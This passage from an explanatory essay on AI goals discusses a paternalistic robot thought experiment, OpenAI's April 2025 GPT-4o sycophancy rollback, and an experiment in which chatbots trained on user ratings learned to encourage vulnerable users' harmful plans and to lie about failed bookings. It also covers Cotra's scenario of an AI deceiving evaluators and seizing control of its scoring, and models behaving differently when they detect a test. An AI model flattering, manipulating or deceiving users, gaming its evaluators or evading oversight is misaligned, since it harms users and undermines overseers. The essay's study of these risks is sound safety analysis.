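|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | −22 | 311 |
| Driving | 12 | −12 | 315 |
| Driving and woodwork | 7 | −7 | 308 |
| Driving, woodwork and swimming | 3 | −3 | 297 |
| All four | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The safety score improves at every step, including the last, where the AI prevents one injury a year by stopping a thousand people from visiting their friends. The other score peaks after the ban on driving. These people have a safe robot driver available, so they gain more from that ban than they lose. A guardian with better values might therefore impose the ban too, but it would go no further.

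In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot cuts whatever its proxy omits to free resources for what the proxy measures. An AI that confines people to keep them safe restricts their freedom for a different reason. It would ban swimming even with unlimited resources, because swimming itself lowers its score.

The argument assumes that a ban prevents more injuries than it causes, which is often false. People who never move become ill, and loneliness is bad for health. A competent AI would take this into account, but it could do so without restoring anyone's freedom, for example by prescribing supervised exercise on a soft floor and arranging for visitors to come one at a time. It would allow activities only in the form that did the most for health with the least risk.

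Adding happiness to the score indirectly protects freedom to some extent, since most people are happier when they can do as they like. That protection lasts only while freedom is the best available way to make them happy. The humanoids can make people happy with surgery instead, and the electrodes and drugs in the earlier thought experiments would have the same effect.

### Overriding means and overriding ends

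Williamson said the story drew its emotional force from his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where people tried to protect him from all its hazards. The root idea of paternalism is treating adults like small children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes this will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

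The third condition excludes some of what the humanoids do. Stopping Underhill at the light also protects other people, so it isn't purely paternalistic in the way that taking away his hammer would be. The AI in the table may not be a paternalist, since it might be minimizing injuries without believing that its captives are better off. The humanoids at least profess such a belief, since one tells Underhill that they have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets.

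Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose if those means are likely to defeat their own ends. If a woman cares more about safety than convenience, a weak paternalist may make her wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist also overrides ends that seem mistaken or irrational. If a motorcyclist cares more about the wind in his hair than about his safety, only a strong paternalist would force him to wear a helmet.

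The humanoids talk like weak paternalists. They keep telling Underhill that human enterprise and self-reliance are no longer *necessary*, as though he valued his business only for income and security. He may well value it partly for those, but he has also told them that he wants to take care of himself, which nobody else can do for him. They treat his independence as an inefficient means to comfort, and so override one of his ends while appearing only to improve his methods.

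The surgery goes beyond the usual definition of strong paternalism. A motorcyclist who is forced to wear a helmet still wants to ride without it, and is free to complain or vote against the law. The humanoids remove the wish itself, so the person no longer objects. Sledge's contentment afterwards can't count as approval of the operation, because the operation produced it.

### When paternalism is justified

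Most people accept some paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives a simple case for it, that if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. He records two liberal objections. One is that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. This objection is strong against officials, who misjudge what is good for strangers, but weaker against an AI that prevents nearly every injury. The other is that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy even when it succeeds in preventing harm.

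The encyclopedia describes several grounds that may justify particular cases of paternalism. The least demanding is soft paternalism, which permits interference to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowingly. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist may hold him back, but must let him go if he still wants to cross once he knows the danger. The humanoids never stop interfering in this way. Underhill would not get his car back even if he fully understood the risks of driving.

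Restricting someone's freedom now may also protect their freedom later. This is essentially Mill's reason for refusing to let people sell themselves into slavery, and it could justify keeping mind-destroying drugs away from people. But this reason can't justify the humanoids' confinement of their captives, who never get their freedom back.

A third ground for interfering is that people would agree to it if they had suitable knowledge and motives. They might accept short interventions to prevent suicide because they know they are prone to depression, and seat-belt laws because they know they discount the future. They might even agree to robot drivers. It is much harder to believe they would agree to a permanent guardian that operates on people who object, especially since the operation would leave them unable to change their minds. Some people in the story welcome the humanoids, but they can't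 consent on Underhill's behalf.

On the consequentialist view, an interference is justified if it does more good than harm. This view may permit the humanoids to keep people captive. The captivity is justified if a person's good consists only of health and long life, but not if it includes making one's own decisions or being respected as an independent agent. The encyclopedia compares this broader view of a person's good to the belief that nobody is made better off in an experience machine.

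### A kind master

If someone repaired the AI's goal so that it gave full credit for woodwork, swimming and friends, the AI would allow most of what it had banned. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, its people would still not be free. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choices at will, whether or not the agent uses it. An employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out, but lets her speak at election time, speaks by permission. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit recalls the Roman image of a slave whose master is so kindly and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave can do almost anything he likes, but only because the master allows it.

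Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The humanoids do most of these things. They take away driving, make independent business ruinous, and tell Underhill that surrendering his property is a legal formality. Pettit's test for adequate security is whether people can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Underhill fails this test badly when he assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy.

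Pettit uses "arbitrary" power to mean unchecked power, and the people under the humanoids have no way to check the power over them. That power is therefore arbitrary in his sense, even if one objects that the humanoids don't interfere "at will" because their directive binds them and they have no whims. Predictability would help people plan their lives, but it wouldn't let them contest a decision or change the directive.

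It is less clear whether a machine can dominate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that neorepublicans, Pettit's school, usually hold that only agents can, meaning beings that can act intentionally on beliefs and desires. It also describes warehouse workers who can't challenge the algorithm that sets their hours and penalties. Neorepublicans usually reply that in such cases some people dominate others through the system. That works for a warehouse with an owner, but the humanoids have escaped even their inventor's control, so unless they are agents, nobody is dominating Underhill in the standard sense.

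Niko Kolodny, a critic of this tradition, thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or standing below another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit presents Kolodny's view, only individual, natural persons can stand in that relation, so Underhill could not be subordinate to a machine. But Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, and that seems to describe Underhill's complaint better.

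### Whether captivity is a means to safety

Two AIs could run identical prisons for different reasons. The first counts injuries, as in the table, and locks people up because free people get hurt. The second defines safety as requiring supervision, so it classifies an unsupervised person as unsafe even if they are in perfect health and nothing nearby could hurt them.

Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test distinguishes the two AIs. Suppose medicine advanced until nobody could be injured. The first AI would have no reason to keep people locked in, so captivity was a means to its goal and the harm was instrumental. The second would keep them locked in, because its concept of safety includes captivity. Its captives' loss is part of the state it aims at, so neither "instrumental" nor "incidental" describes that loss well. "Terminal" fits only loosely, since the AI values the supervision, not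 the harm that results.

The humanoids' explanations leave it unclear whether they supervise people only to keep them safe. They forbid driving because it is dangerous, which suggests that supervision is a means to safety. But they also look forward to the day when every human being is "completely supervised", and their directive tells them to serve people as well as guard them. A machine that values serving people for its own sake has a reason to keep them dependent even when they are in no danger. As long as the world remains dangerous, an observer couldn't easily tell which motive was at work. Safer cars and better hospitals would gradually lead an AI concerned only with safety to relax its restrictions, but they wouldn't change the behavior of one that valued supervision or service for its own sake.

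### The three questions

The humanoids' goal is about people, since they need someone to serve and guard. A goal of only minimizing injuries is less clearly about people, because a world without people would have no injuries. Deaths count against the AI, so it could not kill everyone to reach zero, but it would have a reason to prevent births.

An AI that confines people only to prevent injuries could meet its goal without harming anyone if it could make the world safe enough. It might also allow some freedom if its designers had set a limit on injuries instead of asking for as few as possible. With a limit of seven injuries a year, the AI in the table could let people swim and see their friends. An AI that defines safety as supervision can't meet its goal while anyone is free. Its goal requires harm, as the sadist's does, but would be met just as fully if captivity turned out to be good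 for people.

The kind of harm varies even within the story. The humanoids destroy Sledge's memory because he tried to stop them, so that harm is instrumental in the ordinary sense. Underhill's despair begins as a side effect that doesn't help them. His captivity is a means to their goal if they want him unhurt, but part of the goal itself if they want him in their care.

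## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that sought approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week. The new version praised users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI first published a brief account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and followed it on May 2 with *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave details of the training. In both posts the company is describing its own mistake, and it called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment".

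OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) to quickly reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

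Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which it applauded an acute psychotic episode. In each case, the model went along with the state the user was already in.

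The update was live for less than a week, so it can't account for most of the harm that people have since attributed to GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already getting emails in March 2025 about users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nothing had before. The version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o by October 2026. OpenAI had retired the model by then. These reports don't establish that the chatbot caused the harm in each case.

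### How several small changes could tip the balance

In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and several reward signals rate them. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on what each signal measures and how much weight it gets.

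The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

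Suppose, for example, that a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Two new signals, one of them based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary 80%, thumbs 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
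| Primary 80%, other new signal 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Primary 60%, thumbs 20%, other new signal 20% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If engineers tested either new signal alone, the candid answer would still score higher. With both signals, the flattering answer would score slightly higher, and training would start to favor flattery even though its score on the primary signal was still lower. The real changes may not all have been reward signals. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

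It isn't clear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Its first post presents such feedback as a regular part of shaping its models, while the second describes an additional signal introduced with this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, though it had collected it for a couple of years (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's). Neither of OpenAI's posts reports retraining the model without the new signal, which would have shown how much difference it made. The controlled experiment in the next section gives better evidence of what user feedback can do.

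### Why the review let it through

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but the people this model harmed had done nothing wrong. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's ongoing research on emotional reliance and the mirroring of users was not part of its release process.

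OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the new model with the old one by giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well.

The best warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its metrics were favorable, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe checks.

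Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it because users in the A/B test had returned more often.

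### What OpenAI promised, and what developers test now

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Making people easier to satisfy would also raise the score on that target, a weakness Hibbard conceded in his own. OpenAI also promised to train explicitly against sycophancy and to let users choose between personalities.

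The second post focused on the review process. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavioral problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

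OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company later scored model responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

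These are large improvements, but training against a measure of sycophancy can teach a model to avoid only the sycophancy that the measure detects. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, both could miss subtler flattery. Outside studies make it more likely that the gains are real. Digital Trends reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

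Some users missed the old manner and complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who started the thread complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses.

By 2026 developers were also testing for related problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long test conversations between the model and deliberately difficult simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI checked every reply, not just the last, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. Such tests can catch a model gradually giving way to a user, which a thumbs-up on a single reply would miss.

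Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6. "Wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. Mentions of a possible test had also become much more common in the model's output, which makes good scores harder to interpret, since the model may behave differently when it detects no signs of a test.

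### Whether a trained tendency is a goal

Georgetown Law describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. *« Tu as raison »*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, says chatbots flatter people because of their training, not out of kindness or a desire to please. Training could have given GPT-4o approval as a goal, so that the model chose whatever words it expected to win approval. It could also have given the model habits, such as praising people and taking their side, that operate whether or not they please anyone. Both would have earned the same ratings in training.

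An experiment based on Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test could help distinguish flattery meant to win approval from flattery out of habit. Researchers could convince the model that the user will approve of any answer it gives. A model that flatters only to win approval would then have no reason to, while a habit would continue. But the model might not believe the assurance, or might read it as a request for frankness.

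Researchers could also test the model with users who plainly dislike praise. A model that sought approval would stop praising them, but so would one that had merely learned different habits for different kinds of people. Stronger evidence would be the model using methods it had never practiced, such as asking for thumbs-ups or altering its ratings when it had access to them, because a habit of agreeable speech would not explain that. In this behavioral sense, a system has a goal to the degree that it finds different ways to reach the same result as circumstances change.

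The April 2025 episode is weak evidence that the model flattered users out of habit rather than to win approval. The flattery was so crude that it provoked a backlash, and changing the model's instructions quickly reduced much of the harm. But a model that sought approval incompetently might also overdo its praise, and it could have learned from the new instructions what users disliked.

Some of the behavior may come from a tendency to stay consistent rather than from seeking approval. Anthropic tests whether newer Claude models can recover from conversations that older ones sometimes handled badly. It finds that recovering is harder for a model than starting a new conversation, because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. A chatbot might likewise keep validating a delusion partly because it did so in earlier replies.

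Evidence from inside models also favors several tendencies over a single goal. Clubic reports that a study by four researchers, presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one without noticeably changing the other two. If a single desire for approval drove both flattery and sycophantic agreement, one might expect them to change together. But the finding doesn't rule out such a goal, because a system could pursue it through separate mechanisms.

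Researchers can look for a goal more directly when a model writes out its reasoning. For the Astra card, OpenAI used another model to search Astra's reasoning for thoughts about how graders would score or monitor it, and for cases where it seemed to act on those thoughts in ways that undermined the test. OpenAI found some of both, but cautioned that this method relies on interpreting the written reasoning and doesn't prove what caused the behavior. Thinking about a grader is also different from wanting a user's approval, although a model that wanted approval might well think about graders too.

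OpenAI's choices could have produced an approval-seeking product even if the model had no goal. The company trained on users' ratings, compared versions by how much users liked them, and released one that did well. Breeders can produce friendly dogs in the same way, without any dog wanting to be friendly.

If GPT-4o had only a set of habits, training against them should remove most of the problem, but a model with approval as a goal would have a reason to replace obvious flattery with something the tests don't detect. GPT-5's lower scores are compatible with either explanation. Better evidence would come from checking whether new ways of pleasing users appear as the old ones disappear.

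### The three questions when there may be no goal

All three questions apply only if GPT-4o had a goal. If the goal was people's approval, it was about people. If it was only a high rating, a program that clicked thumbs-up would have satisfied it just as well. If GPT-4o's behavior was only a habit, it wasn't directed at anything, and we can ask only what triggered it. A script posing as a user would probably have triggered it too.

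A goal of winning approval would be satisfied by harmless approval, such as a thumbs-up for a candid and useful answer. But a habit of flattery has no goal to satisfy, so it would continue even when candor pleased the user more.

If the model had a goal, the harm is easier to classify here than in the opiate or electrode cases. Agreeing with an angry user would be a means to approval, and anything rash the user then did would be incidental, because it would add nothing to the approval the model had already won. A strengthened delusion is harder to classify, since the user approves partly because the model has confirmed the delusion. If the model had no goal, the three labels apply only to OpenAI, which wanted satisfied users who came back and caused the harm as a side effect.

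## An experiment that trained chatbots on user feedback

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update doesn't show how much harm user ratings can do by themselves, because several things changed at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested ratings alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, first posted in November 2024. They took chatbots that had already been through safety training and trained them further to get good ratings from users, who were played by other language models.

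Companies have incentives to train chatbots on user feedback. They don't have to pay users for ratings, as they do annotators, and people tend to keep using a product that pleases them.

### Four settings and a simulated audience

Most of the results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small eight-billion-parameter model. The researchers also found large increases in harmful behavior in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

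| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user has a problem such as drinking, gambling or stealing, and wants to give in to it | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Say the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
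| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views are |

A language model simulated a user's feedback by taking the user's point of view and rating each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this too, except in action advice, where they used GPT-4o-mini because Llama's ratings were not realistic enough.

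In each round of training, the chatbot held 160 conversations. The researchers treated the ten highest-rated conversations as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down examples. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes responses labeled good more likely and those labeled bad less likely, and used the new version in the next round. When ratings stopped rising, they ended training and examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

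GPT-4o-mini checked for most of the chatbot's harmful behavior, such as lying or encouraging an addiction. In the action-advice scenario, the simulation recorded whether the user went on to do the harmful thing.

### How quickly the harm appeared

The original model behaved well, except that it gave some poor action advice and tended strongly to agree with users about politics. Nobody showed it how to manipulate people, so it could discover a harmful strategy only through random variation in its replies, and its safety training made harmful replies unlikely. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it to buy more cards. The chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to manage the inventory so that nobody would notice.

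In the first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth. The researchers divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who liked having their bad ideas approved, and a larger group who preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see notes on each user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

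The researchers also tried other cues, since describing users as gullible might make the vulnerable ones too easy to identify. Half the users in these tests were vulnerable. In one version, the only cue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the vulnerable users even faster, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with people it has been told are gullible. In another version, both groups began with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The true rate for vulnerable users may be higher than 75%, because the judge sometimes overlooked milder harms, such as encouraging overspending, unless it was told the user was gullible.

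### Why it pays to single people out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and candid advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and candid advice 8. The table gives the average rating for four ways the chatbot could behave. The last one uses the error rates from the test with identical openings.

| How the chatbot behaves | 2% of users vulnerable | 50% of users vulnerable |
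|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 7.92 | 6.00 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 | 6.00 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users, without mistakes | 8.02 | 8.50 |
| Encourages 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of others | 7.02 | 7.38 |

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that has to treat everyone alike does best by being candid. One that can recognize vulnerable users does better by encouraging them and being candid with the rest (0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02). It gains 5 points per vulnerable user, or an average of 0.1 points across all users. If vulnerable users were rarer, the average gain would be smaller but still positive.

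The training method could magnify even a difference as small as 0.1. About three of the 160 conversations in a round would be with vulnerable users. With these ratings, a candid reply to a vulnerable user would score 4 and rank among the ten worst, while an encouraging reply would score 9 and rank among the ten best. Training would then discourage candor with these users, even though candor worked well on average.

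The calculation changes if the chatbot makes mistakes about who is vulnerable. With the error rates in the last row, trying to target vulnerable users beats treating everyone alike when half of users are vulnerable, but does worse than being candid with everyone when only 2% are. Encouragement is worth the risk only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. When 2% of users are vulnerable, the chatbot therefore needs a cue more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes in the main experiment were clear enough to meet that threshold. Vulnerability is harder to detect in real people, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have much more evidence.

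### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety-training examples into each round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbots' scores on standard safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores could have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In therapy talk and political questions, although the filter removed much of the worst material, the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from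 borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even for the most harmful chatbots. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. General benchmark questions don't trigger the harmful behavior in a chatbot like this, because none of them come from users like those it has learned to exploit.

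### Justifying harm as help

The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasons before replying. One user had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted, and wondered whether a small hit would help him keep his job. When notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and that it needed to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. It told him to take the drug. When the notes instead said he was willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it planned to warn him about relapsing.

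The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. These explanations are weak evidence that it cared about users but had a badly distorted idea of what was good for them. Training had rewarded the advice, not any interest in the user's welfare, and Williams and colleagues describe the explanations as "motivated reasoning" that developed around behavior the chatbot had already learned. They had also needed a very forceful prompt to get detailed reasons at all, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers. An AI's professed concern for people is therefore not proof that it has a caring goal.

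### What later work confirmed and qualified

A language model, rather than real people, supplied the ratings in this experiment, and its guess about how a gambler would respond may be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good experience afterwards. The chatbots were also trained directly on the ratings, while a company would normally combine ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did. The experiment therefore shows that such behavior can emerge, but not how often it would. The researchers reply that a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough for it to emerge. They also cite a study by Wen and others, from about the same time, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people checking their answers.

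*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), a follow-up that used a different training method, found the same selective behavior in some other models but not all. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings, with half the users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk but more in action advice and political questions. When the researchers told the action-advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models were no longer clearly worse, so the role seems to have made them more cautious. Larger models were also better at detecting from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval.

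The training method may explain why some models did not become harmful. KTO used the best and worst of 160 conversations, so one unusual harmful reply could have a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from replies it already gave fairly often. Safety training gave some protection by making harmful replies rare. Two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots. The users in this study were also simulated, and its results may not hold for much larger models.

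Other papers differ on how much ordinary sycophancy they attribute to training on preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this training could increase it. If people favor answers that accept their premises, a preference model gives agreement higher scores, and training a chatbot to raise those scores makes it agree more. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy predated preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from the people they were talking to, so the finding doesn't contradict the experiment. It does suggest that a flattering chatbot may not have learned to flatter from its users' ratings.

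### Cotra's argument about evaluation

Ajeya Cotra described the general worry in 2022, before the experiment, in *Without specific countermeasures*. She imagined a company that trains a powerful AI called Alex by having people evaluate its work on many kinds of task. The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher score than honest work. Alex can plan and understands how its training works, and it learns to look safe while deceiving people when that raises its score. If the company catches and penalizes a deception, Alex may simply become more careful. Once many copies of Alex are deployed and people can no longer follow what they do, the best way to secure high scores may be to take control of the scoring and remove anyone who could interfere.

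The experiment supports the first part of this argument. The chatbots learned to exploit mistakes in their users' ratings, and when a filter blocked false bookings, one of them found another way to mislead users, which the filter missed. But they didn't need to understand their training to do this, since selecting the highest-rated replies was enough. The experiment didn't test whether a model would plan around its evaluators or try to take over.

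Cotra also thought that this kind of training, combined with obvious safety measures, seemed sufficient for everyday problems such as encouraging addiction or self-harm. Those problems emerged in therapy talk, and the obvious measures only partly fixed them. But her claim was about what would make a product commercially and politically viable, and a chatbot that harms 2% of its users while pleasing the rest might be viable.

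Her evaluators work for the company, whereas in the experiment the users who rate the chatbot are also the people it harms. This makes exploitation easier, because users reveal their own weaknesses when they ask for help. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators generally share.

### Whether a wish for high scores is cheap to satisfy

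In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), Alex Mallen proposes that if an AI wants only high scores, its developers could simply give it high scores. He compares this desire to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can drive people to steal if they have no honest way to eat. Developers would find out what an AI wants, provide it if it is easy to provide, and stop if they caught the AI undermining their control.

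Suppose an AI values a perfect score at 1 and getting caught at 0. If its developers promise it 0.99 for cooperating and it is 90% sure they will keep their word, cooperation is worth about 0.89, so it would have reason to rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 89%. If it expected only 0.4 from cooperating, a chance above 40% would be enough. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a related proposal to train AIs to prefer a modest certain payment to a larger gamble, which would make them easier to pay not to rebel.

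Mallen acknowledges several difficulties. The AI may not believe the promise, or may hide what it wants. It might work less hard once it is satisfied. If it also has more ambitious goals, fulfilling the easily satisfied one could leave it free to concentrate on those. An AI far more powerful than people might take control anyway. Some wishes are also hard to satisfy, including a wish to cause harm and one that depends on things developers don't control.

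Whether the proposal would help the vulnerable users in the experiment depends on the chatbot's goal. If the goal is a high recorded score for its reply, developers can record a 10 whatever the user thinks. If the goal is the user's approval, developers can't supply it, because only the user can. If the chatbot merely has a habit of encouraging people who seem dependent, the habit would continue whatever score developers guaranteed.

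Developers also could not offer the guarantee until training was over, because if every reply earned a 10, the chatbot would have no best and worst conversations to learn from. By then, it would already have learned from the ratings whom to exploit. The test suggested earlier for GPT-4o would be useful here too, to see whether a trained chatbot stops encouraging vulnerable users once its developers have promised it a perfect score. If it does, the proposal would protect users as well as developers.

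### The three questions

As with GPT-4o, whether the goal is about people depends on whether the chatbots learned to seek approval or only a high number, and they may have learned no goal at all. A chatbot trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers gave it booking tasks. This suggests it learned something broader than a narrow habit, but it had already learned to leave out bad news about smoking and drinking, and hiding a failed booking may have been the same habit in a new setting.

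A chatbot with the goal of winning high ratings could often achieve it without causing harm. Eshuijs and colleagues found that in therapy conversations, larger models earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful, and that asking the user questions tended to raise the rating. This was harder in booking assistance, because the booking always failed and users disliked being told so.

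If the chatbots did have such a goal, the kind of harm would depend on the setting. In therapy talk, a relapse after the rating is incidental, like the rash acts of GPT-4o's users. In action advice, the user does the harmful thing, enjoys it, and then rates the chatbot more highly. This harm is closer to instrumental because the harmful act is a step toward the rating, although any later illness or debt is still a side effect. In booking assistance, the user's false belief is the means to the rating, and the missed flight is incidental.

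## Maximizing engagement in feeds and companion apps

The chatbots in the previous experiment learned from ratings that users gave deliberately. Social media companies learn mostly from users' behavior, such as what they click, how long they watch and whether they reply. The industry calls this behavior engagement, and a company can measure it without asking users whether they are pleased.

Social media feeds have to select which posts to show. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million people use X, formerly Twitter, each day and create about 400 million posts, but each person reads only a few hundred. A typical recommender system removes illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts, ranks them and mixes in advertisements. The company earns money from the advertisements, so it wants to keep people entertained and using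 the service. That aim is too vague for a computer to use when choosing between two posts, so the company uses predictions of specific user actions as a proxy.

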